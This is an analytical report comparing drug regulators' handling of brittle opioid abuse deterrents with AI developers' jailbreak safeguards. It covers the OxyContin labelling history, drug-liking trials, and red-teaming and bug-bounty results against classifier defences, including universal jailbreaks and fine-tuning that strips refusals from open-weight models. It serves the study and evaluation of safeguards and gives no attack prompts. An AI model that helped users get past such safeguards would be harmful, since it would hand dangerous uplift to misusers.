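# Releasing Capable AI Models When Misuse Safeguards Are Known to Be Brittle: Lessons from Drug Regulation

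## What does it mean to release a product whose misuse safeguard can be beaten?

OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, approved OxyContin for moderate to severe pain on December 12, 1995. Patients take it every twelve hours, rather than every six as with ordinary oxycodone. The approved label also included the claim that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The FDA deleted that claim in July 2001. By then, reports of overdose and death from prescription opioids, especially OxyContin, were rising sharply.

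Slow release turned out to be a *brittle safeguard*, meaning a protection against misuse that works on ordinary attempts but fails against some determined ones. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models now release products with such safeguards and say openly that some users will get past them. Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for three decades, and much of their experience began with OxyContin.

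### The evidence behind the 1995 label

Purdue Pharma, the manufacturer, had no clinical study showing that people abused OxyContin less than other painkillers. Its application showed only that the tablet was as safe and effective as immediate-release oxycodone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which a related company, Purdue Frederick, accepted with its guilty plea in 2007. The FDA's medical reviewer had written of the safety data: "I would not allow a 'better' claim." In a 2003 deposition quoted in Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017), Robert Reder, a former Purdue vice president, explained that the company saw no need to measure oxycodone's abuse potential further because US law already placed the drug in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled class of legal medicines.

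The FDA did have indirect evidence. Research on other drugs suggested that people who abuse drugs prefer the fast-acting ones. Purdue Pharma (2017), answering questions from Marketplace, listed six papers on this subject, including a 1995 experiment in which Mumford and colleagues found signs of lower abuse liability in a slow-release form of the sedative alprazolam. The FDA also relied on the record of MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine, which doctors had used since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. That record was weaker support than it looked, because MS Contin had been marketed much less heavily than OxyContin would be. Purdue spent roughly six to twelve times as much promoting OxyContin in its first six years as it had spent on MS Contin.

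The reasoning also assumed that people would take the tablet as intended. *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FDA had not recognized that abusers could disrupt the slow release and get an immediate high. By the FDA's account, the 1995 label did warn that defeating the slow release could kill, but the agency failed to foresee how many people would do it. On either account, the safeguard made matters worse once someone had beaten it, because slow release allowed Purdue to put more oxycodone into one tablet than an ordinary pill contains. Drug Enforcement Administration officials told GAO that the large dose and easily compromised formulation made OxyContin a target.

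Nobody has established who wrote the sentence, which was added to the draft label between December 1994 and August 1995. Purdue says the FDA suggested it. Reder thought so too, though he acknowledged putting the words "delayed absorption" into a draft himself, probably while on the phone with the agency. Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's review and later took a job at Purdue, could not remember who wrote it. During the same period, Purdue received a report on focus groups with about 40 doctors. The report recommended clinical studies on the grounds that proof of lower abuse could greatly increase sales for non-cancer pain. Purdue did not run the studies before launch, and it denies that the report influenced the label.

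Purdue supervisors told sales representatives to use the label's sentence in promotion, and some representatives dropped the hedge "believed" and told doctors outright that OxyContin had less abuse potential than immediate-release opioids. Yearly sales rose from about $45 million in 1996 to $1.35 billion in 2001. By the FDA's figures, the number of people who reported using the drug non-medically rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003. In 2001 the agency removed the sentence and added a boxed warning, its strongest kind, that OxyContin's abuse liability was comparable to morphine's. FDA officials later told GAO that the original wording was "unfortunate", though it reflected what they knew at the time. In 2007 Judge James P. Jones, in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc.*, accepted the company's guilty plea to misbranding the drug with intent to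 defraud or mislead. The company agreed to pay $600 million, and three executives agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million.

It is impossible to say how much of the harm goes back to that one sentence. The abuse data were so poor that GAO could not even relate the drug's availability to the places where people abused it. The narrower, clearer failure is that a plausible hypothesis about slow absorption became an official statement about misuse, and then a sales argument, before anyone had tested it in a clinical study.

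### Deliberate misuse and side effects

A side effect is harm to someone who uses a product properly. Clinical trials are reasonably good at finding side effects because patients in the trial, like those who later take the drug, are trying to follow the instructions. People who misuse a drug are trying to get around the instructions, and they can learn from one another. According to Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which five academics at Ohio State University wrote for the FDA, evidence from trials and labeled use is enough to judge the safety of many drugs, but it misses important effects of opioids, including effects on families and communities.

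The FDA and AI developers use "misuse" differently, which can confuse readers who come from AI. FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), a guidance document for manufacturers, defines "abuse" as intentional non-therapeutic use, even once, for a desired psychological or physiological effect. It defines "misuse" as therapeutic use in an inappropriate way, as when a patient in pain takes more than the doctor prescribed. AI developers say "misuse" when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as through a cyberattack, which is much closer to what the FDA calls abuse. When a model gives an honest user bad medical advice, the harm is more like a side effect.

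Addiction does not always begin with misuse, because a patient who follows every instruction can become addicted. The original OxyContin label described such cases as rare. In 2001 the FDA added that no data existed to show how often they occurred.

### What the FDA weighs and what it can require

The FDA may approve a drug only if it finds the drug safe and effective for a stated use, where "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. Evidence of effectiveness typically comes from one or two well-controlled clinical trials. The manufacturer generally does not have to show that the drug is better or safer than those already on sale. For some drugs, the agency also considers risks to the wider public, including misuse and accidental exposure.

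The need for pain relief and the harm from opioid misuse are both large. According to figures cited by Brillient Corporation, about one in five people in the United States had chronic pain in 2019, and 7.4 percent had pain that frequently limited their life or work. In the same year, more than 9.7 million people misused prescription opioids, and about 1.6 million had an opioid use disorder.

A manufacturer can improve the balance by changing the product. An *abuse-deterrent formulation* is a version of a drug that is harder or less rewarding to crush, snort or inject, though still possible to abuse. Some manufacturers use physical or chemical barriers, as Purdue did when it reformulated OxyContin in 2010. Others add a substance that blocks the opioid's effect after tampering, or one that makes tampering unpleasant. The FDA asks that such properties "meaningfully deter abuse, even if they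 do not fully prevent abuse". It doesn't require a fixed amount of deterrence, and generally expects a manufacturer to show the effect by comparing the product with another.

FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics*, a page for the public, states that abuse-deterrent opioids are not "abuse- or addiction-proof". This is because a tablet that delivers its opioid to the patient will also deliver it to anyone else who swallows it, and swallowing intact pills is one of the most common forms of abuse. Deterrents mostly target *non-oral abuse*, meaning snorting, smoking or injecting. The FDA also warns manufacturers that a drug which resists snorting but not injection may push people toward injecting, which has a greater risk of spreading infectious disease. Switching to another product when one becomes harder to misuse is called *substitution*.

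The FDA can also place conditions on how a company sells the drug. OxyContin had no risk management plan in 1995 because such plans were not yet in use. Purdue agreed to one in 2001, and other opioid makers ran similar programs, but the agency eventually concluded that these did not adequately manage misuse, addiction and overdose. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 allowed the agency to require these plans, which it could previously only request.

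The Act lets the FDA require a *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (REMS), a safety program that becomes a condition of selling the drug. A light REMS may be only a patient leaflet and a plan for informing doctors. Under the strictest conditions, called *elements to assure safe use*, the FDA may require certified prescribers, enrolled patients or supervised dosing, or allow the drug only in hospitals. One program can cover a single product or a whole class of drugs from several companies. Makers of brand-name drugs must also assess, on a set timetable, whether the program is meeting its goals. The legal test is whether the drug needs a REMS for its benefits to outweigh its risks. The FDA can therefore approve a drug whose risks would be too high without the conditions, but the case for approval then depends heavily on whether the conditions work.

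The Act also gave the FDA more power after approval. A *postmarketing requirement* is a study that the FDA requires a company to carry out once a drug is on sale. Companies that sell brand-name opioids with abuse-deterrent claims must study the effects of those products in real-world use. The results can change the conditions under which a drug is sold. For example, after two required studies estimated the risks of addiction and overdose, the FDA ordered opioid makers to add those estimates to their labels. As a last resort, the FDA can withdraw approval when new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe, but it usually does not need to because manufacturers often stop selling the drug when the agency asks.

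### How AI safeguards work and leak

AI developers face a similar conflict. A large language model can help a researcher develop vaccines or an engineer defend a network, and much of the same knowledge would help an attacker. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cautions that removing all such dual-use content would severely degrade models for legitimate science, medicine and security work. Developers therefore leave much of the capability in place and rely more heavily on safeguards around it.

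*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Developers train it on examples of good refusals, then reward the behavior they want in further training. This changes how the model responds without removing its capabilities, much as an abuse-deterrent tablet still contains its full dose of opioid.

A *classifier* is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. With classifiers in place, an attacker has to fool several systems at once. But a stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests (*false positives*). Anthropic knowingly accepted more false positives when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

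A *jailbreak* is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A *universal jailbreak* unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, while a *narrow jailbreak* unlocks only one or a few. The difference matters when reading developers' claims. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic reported a defense in which testers had found narrow jailbreaks but no universal ones. CNAS holds that every model is vulnerable in principle. A model learns the boundary between what to answer and what to refuse from a limited set of examples, so that boundary will be wrong in places. Developers can make the errors harder to find, and CNAS thinks they can harden defenses enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum.

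A narrow jailbreak that gives serious help with a weapon could be worse than a universal one that yields only what a search engine would, so counting jailbreaks does not settle how dangerous they are. The danger also depends on what is usually called *uplift*, which is how much a model adds to what a misuser could already do with other available tools.

The form of release determines which safeguards a developer can keep running. A *hosted model* runs on computers the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, patch a weakness or close an account. It can also offer *trusted access*, which limits a model, or its riskier abilities, to vetted users. Anyone can download the files of an *open-weight model*, so the developer can neither monitor nor recall it. Whoever has the files can also train the model further, and the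 Frontier Model Forum reports that a surprisingly small amount of harmful training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

### Refusal, open sale or sale under conditions

A regulator or developer who knows that a safeguard can be beaten can refuse to release the product, sell it openly and rely on the safeguard, or sell it under conditions meant to still work when the safeguard fails.

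Refusing to release a product takes it away from everyone who would have used it well. How much harm refusal prevents depends on how much the product would add to what a misuser can already do, and on whether they can easily get an equivalent drug or model elsewhere. Open sale spares legitimate users the paperwork but relies almost entirely on the safeguard to prevent misuse. OxyContin in 1995 came fairly close to open sale. Doctors had to prescribe it under the same Schedule II rules as other strong opioids, but the FDA imposed no special program to detect or limit abuse.

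Conditions on release mean that preventing misuse doesn't depend on the safeguard alone, but they can also deter legitimate users. Certification and enrollment can put off doctors and patients who would have used a drug properly, and identity checks can do the same to researchers who need a model. Tightening the safeguard instead can also hinder legitimate use. The FDA wants opioids without abuse deterrents to stay available because some patients, such as some in hospice care, cannot swallow a tablet whole. Similarly, an overcautious classifier blocks a biologist's ordinary question. For an open-weight model, most conditions can only be imposed before release.

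The choice also depends on how easily the safeguard fails, and for whom. A deterrent that stops most casual misusers may justify light conditions on release, while one that a beginner can defeat protects hardly anyone. The FDA approved OxyContin's label without a clinical study that could have shown which kind of deterrent the drug had.

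## How is a safeguard tested before release?

The 2015 guidance on abuse-deterrent opioids, reprinted in FDA (2018), explains how to run the kind of clinical study that OxyContin lacked in 1995. It calls for three categories of evidence before approval and a fourth after the drug goes on sale. AI developers have no such common protocol. They mostly have skilled people attack a safeguard and record how long it holds, which is similar to drug companies' laboratory tests.

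### The FDA's four categories

In Category 1 studies, laboratory technicians try to defeat the formulation, using both simple and sophisticated methods, and record how much effort it takes. Once a method works, they don't need to try a harder one. They also try the same methods on a comparison product. The guidance also suggests asking people who abuse prescription opioids how they would approach the product.

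Category 2 studies measure drug levels in the body. Volunteers take the product intact and also in the manipulated form that released the most opioid in the laboratory. Researchers track how high and how fast the opioid's concentration in the blood rises, because a faster rise is generally associated with more abuse. Healthy volunteers can take part if they also receive naltrexone, which blocks the opioid's effects.

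Category 3 studies are *drug-liking trials*. The participants are recreational opioid users experienced with the route under study, such as snorting. Generally, they are neither physically dependent on opioids nor seeking treatment. A preliminary round screens out anyone who cannot tell the opioid from a placebo. The rest take the deterrent product, an ordinary version of the opioid and a placebo on separate occasions. The order is random and, as far as possible, participants don't know which one they are taking. They rate how much they like each one from 0 (strong dislike) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (strong liking). The main result is the average of their peak ratings.

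A slightly lower rating for the deterrent product is not enough. Write C for the average peak rating of the ordinary drug and T for that of the deterrent product. The company should show that

C − T > d × (C − 50)

where d is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the company fixes in advance. The bracket on the right is the ordinary drug's appeal above neutral, so d is the share of that appeal which the formulation must remove. The guidance does not set a value for d. It does ask for a check that the ordinary drug beats the placebo by a margin of at least 15 points, because otherwise the trial could not have detected a difference in liking.

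Category 4 studies begin once the drug is on sale and measure abuse by each route, addiction, overdose and death in the population. They should cover the whole country or several large regions, and at least one should include a high-risk group such as known drug abusers. Researchers also have to track other opioids over the same period. Abuse of a product can fall because of a prescription monitoring program or a change in policing, and without comparison drugs researchers would wrongly attribute the fall to the formulation.

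Some products fail these tests. By October 2018 the FDA had approved ten opioids with labels that describe deterrent properties. Another opioid, Apadaz, failed its laboratory and human studies, and its label describes the failure so that doctors know. Arymo ER, a morphine tablet, earned claims that it deters injecting and snorting, but not abuse by mouth. In the oral trial, participants gave the manipulated tablet a lower liking score but were not significantly less willing to take it again.

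### The RoxyBond trial

RoxyBond is an immediate-release oxycodone tablet that the FDA approved in April 2017. Its manufacturer, Inspirion Delivery Sciences, described the drug-liking trial in its *RoxyBond Briefing Document* (2017). Each participant received four treatments in random order: manipulated RoxyBond, snorted; manipulated Roxicodone (an ordinary oxycodone tablet), snorted; intact RoxyBond, swallowed; and a placebo.

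Peak liking averaged 83 for snorted Roxicodone, 33 points above the neutral score of 50. It averaged 71 for snorted RoxyBond, so the formulation removed 12 of those 33 points, or about 36 percent. If a company had set d at 0.3, the difference would have to exceed 9.9 points. The observed difference does, but the company would also have to show that the excess was not due to chance. Of the 29 participants, 25 liked RoxyBond less than Roxicodone, including 17 who liked it less by at least 30 percent, and four showed no reduction.

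A score of 71 is still well above neutral. The participants also rated the whole experience 12 and 24 hours after each dose. Snorted Roxicodone scored 81, snorted RoxyBond 64, and RoxyBond swallowed intact 78. Swallowing the deterrent tablet was thus almost as attractive as snorting the ordinary one, so the trial supports only a claim about snorting.

The trial behind OxyContin's 2013 label had a more uneven result. Thirty recreational users took part and 27 finished. When participants snorted the tablets, average peak liking fell from 94.0 for the original to 80.4 for the reformulated version, but about 43 percent of participants showed no reduction. The FDA approved the reformulated tablet on April 5, 2010, three days before the last participant completed the trial, because approval required only evidence that the new tablet delivered oxycodone in the same way as the old one. The label's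 claim about snorting came three years later.

Drug-liking trials omit much of what affects misuse in practice. Researchers prepare the samples, so the scores do not measure how many people would give up while trying to prepare the drug themselves. Most participants are not dependent on opioids, and someone in withdrawal may tolerate a product that a recreational user would reject. Participants also cannot buy a different drug instead, as people outside the trial can. Trials of injection are even more artificial because researchers use a solution made to imitate a crushed tablet, which may be unsafe to inject. The FDA accepted such a study for Embeda, a morphine capsule, but said it did not know whether the result would predict less injecting in practice.

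Inspirion nevertheless tried to forecast non-medical use from its result. It applied a published statistical model in which a 5-point drop in overall liking goes with about 10 percent less non-medical use. For RoxyBond's 17-point drop, the model predicted a fall of 34 percent. The company acknowledged that the model dealt with extended-release products and did not separate snorting from other routes, so the figure is best read as a rough guess.

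### How developers attack their own safeguards

AI developers test a safeguard by attacking it, which they call *red-teaming*. In a *bug bounty*, they pay outsiders for successful attacks. Developers usually report how many hours were spent attacking the safeguard, what share of attacks succeeded, whether anyone found a universal jailbreak, and how many harmless requests the safeguard blocked.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is an early and well-documented example. The company trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. It then invited outsiders to try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by these classifiers answer ten forbidden questions, mostly on the science behind weapons of mass destruction. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. To win the prize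 of up to $15,000, a participant had to find a single technique that worked on all ten questions, and nobody did. But the protected version also refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computing power needed to run the model rose by 23.7 percent.

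In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguard held for five days. On the last two days, four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 people who had passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats. Real attackers would have had a harder time for two reasons. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of patching them.

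The next version appeared in January 2026. It runs a low-compute check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, red-teamers spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the new defenses, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, and it adds about 1 percent to computing costs. All of these measures improved greatly over the earlier version, even though stronger defenses usually refuse more harmless requests.

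However, the hours and skill needed for the first success are more informative than the success rate per attempt. A single universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats was enough to beat the 2025 demonstration, so finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts does not show that the risk is negligible. An attacker loses little by failing on a system that does not respond to failed attempts, and can reuse a universal jailbreak.

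How capable the model remains after a jailbreak also matters. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaks lowered the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. The loss varied widely between techniques, so Anthropic expects that attackers could find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

### Time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several developers and often reports how long its experts need to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by an AISI researcher and from the same month, says the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. That is a 42-fold increase,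 so the two figures probably describe the same pair of models.

Every frontier model that AISI had tested by then could still be jailbroken, but the time it took varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, because developers had put most of their work into the most serious risks. Times also differed by company, from around 30 minutes to around five hours, according to Davies. More capable models were hardly more resistant than less capable ones. Safeguards improved where a developer had invested in them.

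In April 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

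The next model's safeguards were not much better. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's documentation by the security vendor Penligent, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its full performance on hacking benchmarks, whereas jailbreaking weakened the models in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI says it reproduced the specific attacks and blocked them before release.

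The time needed to jailbreak a model depends on the attacking team and its tools as well as the safeguard, so these times do not show that safeguards had stopped improving. Attackers improve too, and in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A measured time goes out of date when either the safeguard or the attackers' methods change.

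Outsiders know much less about Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that all three exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In summer 2026 an outside panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded developers' risk assessment. It gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Those grades cover how companies assess risk in general, so they are weak evidence of how long any one safeguard lasts. More direct evidence comes from research by one of the paper's two authors, which combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks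 in two of four frontier models.

Drug companies run their own trials, but the FDA reviews the data. AI developers mostly grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, even in published results, often using private rubrics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers have reason to grade leniently. Confidentiality agreements in the bounty programs on biological and chemical weapons also stop participants from publishing their findings without permission.

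Open-weight models are easier targets than closed systems, and Davies estimated that attacking them takes one-fifteenth of the effort. In October 2026 AISI assessed how well filtering the training data protects open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and removed little else, but its protection did not necessarily survive if someone downloaded the model and trained it further. A test that only tries to get past refusals would miss this further training, which is the more serious attack on these models.

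### The conflicting accounts of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic protected Claude Fable 5 against cyber misuse with new classifiers. CNAS reported that AISI had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it within days. Anthropic said that a bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts had not produced a universal jailbreak. Both statements are correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, shows that they refer to different tests and standards of success.

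| Test | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
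| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One serious task completed, some simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of tasks completed |

AISI's first jailbreak got Fable 5 to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, AISI sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably make it complete a long one. Anthropic reserves "universal" for a technique that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, which AISI had not shown. The word could reasonably apply to AISI's result if it means any technique that works on many different questions.

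Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They did not last that long on single questions. AISI's test was too short to show whether they would on long tasks, and AISI was still modifying its attack when the model was released. AISI also warned that its times for Fable 5 were not comparable with those for other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. Comparing Fable 5's "few hours" with GPT-5.5's six would therefore be a mistake, particularly as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak did work on multi-step tasks.

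The bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants could not automate their attacks through a programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier blocked them. In the public part, they attacked an older model with similar but not identical defenses. Tests that use known attacks mainly show whether the developer has kept up with them. Another outside tester tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers, although AISI's experts had obtained some within hours.

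The automated attacker gives the cleanest comparison because it attempted the same tasks with several models. It completed 73 percent with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards were clearly stronger than its predecessors', but another reported jailbreak led to the model's withdrawal within days of release.

Part of that strength came from Anthropic accepting more false positives. The classifiers stop a "safety margin" of low-risk requests, which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The system card reports wrongful refusal rates of 0.01 percent through the programming interface and 0.49 percent in Anthropic's own app, but these figures may not reflect the extra false positives. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8, which can still answer it, so a security engineer may lose the better model for that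 request without receiving a refusal.

Later models have not improved on every measure. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Hours and success rates don't measure uplift. After Fable 5's withdrawal, Anthropic drafted a *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published the draft when it brought the model back. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

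A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes. *Capability gain* is the scale's name for uplift, and *breadth* is how many different targets and tasks the technique works on. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, and *discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if the flaw will take a long time to patch, but cannot lower it.

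Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have had a large capability gain and a high severity. A jailbreak that made a model find the same flaw today would have no capability gain, because every security scanner already detects it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is scored level 0, regardless of how broad or easy it is.

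The FDA treats abuse deterrents similarly. It judges a new formulation against the products on the market at the time, so a reduction in abuse that counts as meaningful one year may not count later. In both fields, a safeguard's rating can change even when the product has not. The choice of baseline is therefore important for AI, and open to dispute. A developer that assumes attackers already have good tools will find less uplift from a jailbreak, and so rate it as milder, than one that assumes they have little.

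### From effort to harm

Tests of drug and AI safeguards both mainly measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguard. Drug-liking trials also measure how rewarding the drug remains afterward, and some AI tests measure how capable the model remains. None of these tests measure harm in the population, which depends on how many people try to defeat the safeguard, how much skill and patience they have, how quickly a working method spreads, and what people do when they fail. Laboratory tests and bug bounties can reveal very little about these factors.

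The FDA acknowledged in its guidance that it had limited data connecting premarket results with abuse after approval. It therefore treats those results as predictions. If Category 4 studies do not confirm them, or if they show people switching to a more dangerous route of abuse, the agency may change the label.

The 5 percent figure for Fable 5 is the share of test tasks that one automated attacker completed, not a prediction. Blocking 95 percent of test tasks does not mean preventing 95 percent of the harm. Anthropic thinks the completed tasks are not a sign of serious weakness, because some were simple and had legitimate uses. That may well be right, but one serious task among them could matter more than all the others combined.

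## Did abuse-deterrent opioids reduce abuse and overdose?

Drug-liking trials predict that people will snort and inject a deterrent tablet less. The best test of that prediction is the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin, because the drug was one of the most widely abused opioids in the United States, Purdue replaced the old tablet nationwide within months, and researchers have followed the results for more than a decade. People did snort and inject OxyContin less after the change, but nobody has shown that fewer people died of overdoses. Two of the most detailed studies suggest that extra heroin deaths offset any lives the new tablet saved.

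### How the new tablet replaced the old one

The new tablet contains polyethylene oxide, a polymer that makes it harder to crush and turns it into a gel when wet. The FDA had turned down an earlier application, partly because the supporting studies were poor. Purdue had also planned to keep selling its two strongest tablets in the original form under the same name, and the agency feared that doctors would assume those were protected too. Wolfe (2020) quotes the FDA's internal review on this point in *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*, testimony for the consumer group Public Citizen. According to the same review, the agency's outside advisers had noted by the end of 2009 that the new tablet would not protect anyone who swallowed too many. They wanted the FDA to require a study of abuse in the community as a condition of approval.

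The FDA approved the tablet in April 2010 with that condition, and Purdue stopped shipping the original in August. In 2013 the agency ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the original for reasons of safety or effectiveness, so no other company could sell a generic copy of it.

That ruling was valuable to Purdue, which got about 80 percent of its worldwide sales from OxyContin in 2003. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 80 internal documents from 1996 to 2010 and concluded that Purdue first proposed a deterrent version to protect its patents and keep out a generic competitor. After Purdue won a patent case against that competitor in 2006, it slowed the work until 2009. This commercial motive doesn't mean that the tablet failed, but Purdue employees co-wrote several of the early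 evaluations, so the independent ones deserve more weight.

### The four required studies

Purdue carried out four studies at the FDA's request, finishing the last in 2019. Each compared the years before the reformulation with the years after. The study sizes and results below come from the medical news site MDedge, and the FDA staff's conclusions come from Wolfe's testimony.

| Data source | Size | Result | FDA staff's conclusion |
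|---|---|---|---|
| People assessed for substance use or entering opioid addiction treatment | 66,897 assessments | Snorting and injecting of OxyContin in the past 30 days fell by up to 52 percent relative to other opioids | Non-oral abuse fell; evidence on overall abuse not compelling |
| Calls to US poison centers | 308,465 calls | Calls about intentional OxyContin exposure fell by up to 28 percent right after the change | Wider trends could explain the fall |
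| People entering methadone clinics or other treatment programs | 63,528 people | OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27 percent relative to other opioids; no data on route | Mixed, not compelling |
| Insurance claims | 297,836 patients on OxyContin, 659,673 on a comparison opioid | No evidence of a change in fatal and nonfatal overdoses | No reduction in overdose risk shown |

The first study was the most convincing because participants reported how they took the drug. Snorting and injecting fell more for OxyContin than for comparison drugs such as extended-release morphine and immediate-release hydrocodone. But the study showed no decline in swallowing, the most common form of abuse, according to Awesome Capital's *FDA Panel* (2020), a repost of a MedPage Today report.

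The insurance study measured the most important outcome, but only for patients with a prescription. Someone who bought OxyContin from a patient would not appear in its OxyContin group. The study therefore provides little evidence about the people whose access to an easily abused tablet changed most.

### The votes of September 2020

In September 2020, the FDA asked 28 advisers from two of its committees to vote on three questions about the new tablet. According to Brillient Corporation's review for the agency, they voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse of OxyContin by at least one non-oral route. They voted 26 to 2 against the claim that it had reduced overall abuse of OxyContin, and 26 to 1, with one abstention, against the claim that it had reduced the risk of opioid overdose.

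The second question was about OxyContin alone, so people switching to other drugs cannot explain the negative vote. The advisers were not persuaded that the reformulation had reduced OxyContin abuse when they counted every route of abuse. They had heard that a wide range of surveys showed OxyContin abuse falling after 2010, but their doubt was mostly about whether the reformulation had caused the fall. A "no" vote meant that the evidence was insufficient, which is weaker than a finding that the tablet had no effect.

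Few of even the advisers who voted yes on non-oral abuse rated the evidence better than moderate, and the advisers could not agree on how large a reduction must be to count as "meaningful". Lewis Nelson, a toxicologist at Rutgers who voted no on all three questions, called the data "exceptionally confounded". US opioid prescriptions peaked at 260 million in 2012 and fell 41 percent by 2019. New treatment centers were opening, and police were closing *pill mills*, clinics that sold opioid prescriptions with little medical reason. Some doctors may have given the new tablet mainly to patients they considered risky, while patients who wanted to snort a drug could ask for a different one. Jon Zibbell of the research institute RTI International, who also voted no, complained that researchers had had years to run better studies.

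Some advisers also wanted to replace the term "abuse-deterrent" with "crush-resistant", because doctors were taking the existing term to mean that the drug was less addictive. Michael Sprintz, a pain and addiction physician, warned of "a false sense of security".

### How much of the decline was due to the tablet?

Defenders of the reformulation have a good reply to the negative votes: the tablet was designed to prevent snorting and injecting, and those routes did decline. Two Purdue employees, Coplan and Chilcoat, in *Effects of Reformulating OxyContin on Opioid Abuse in 6 National US Abuse Surveillance Systems*, make the fullest version of this case. They compared the year before the change with 2011 to 2013 and left out the six months when both tablets were widely available. After adjusting for population, they found these reductions in OxyContin abuse:

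| Data source | All routes | Oral | Non-oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Poison Data System | 55% | 54% | 63% |
| RADARS poison centers | 55% | 52% | 74% |
| Treatment centers | 48% | 24% | 55% |

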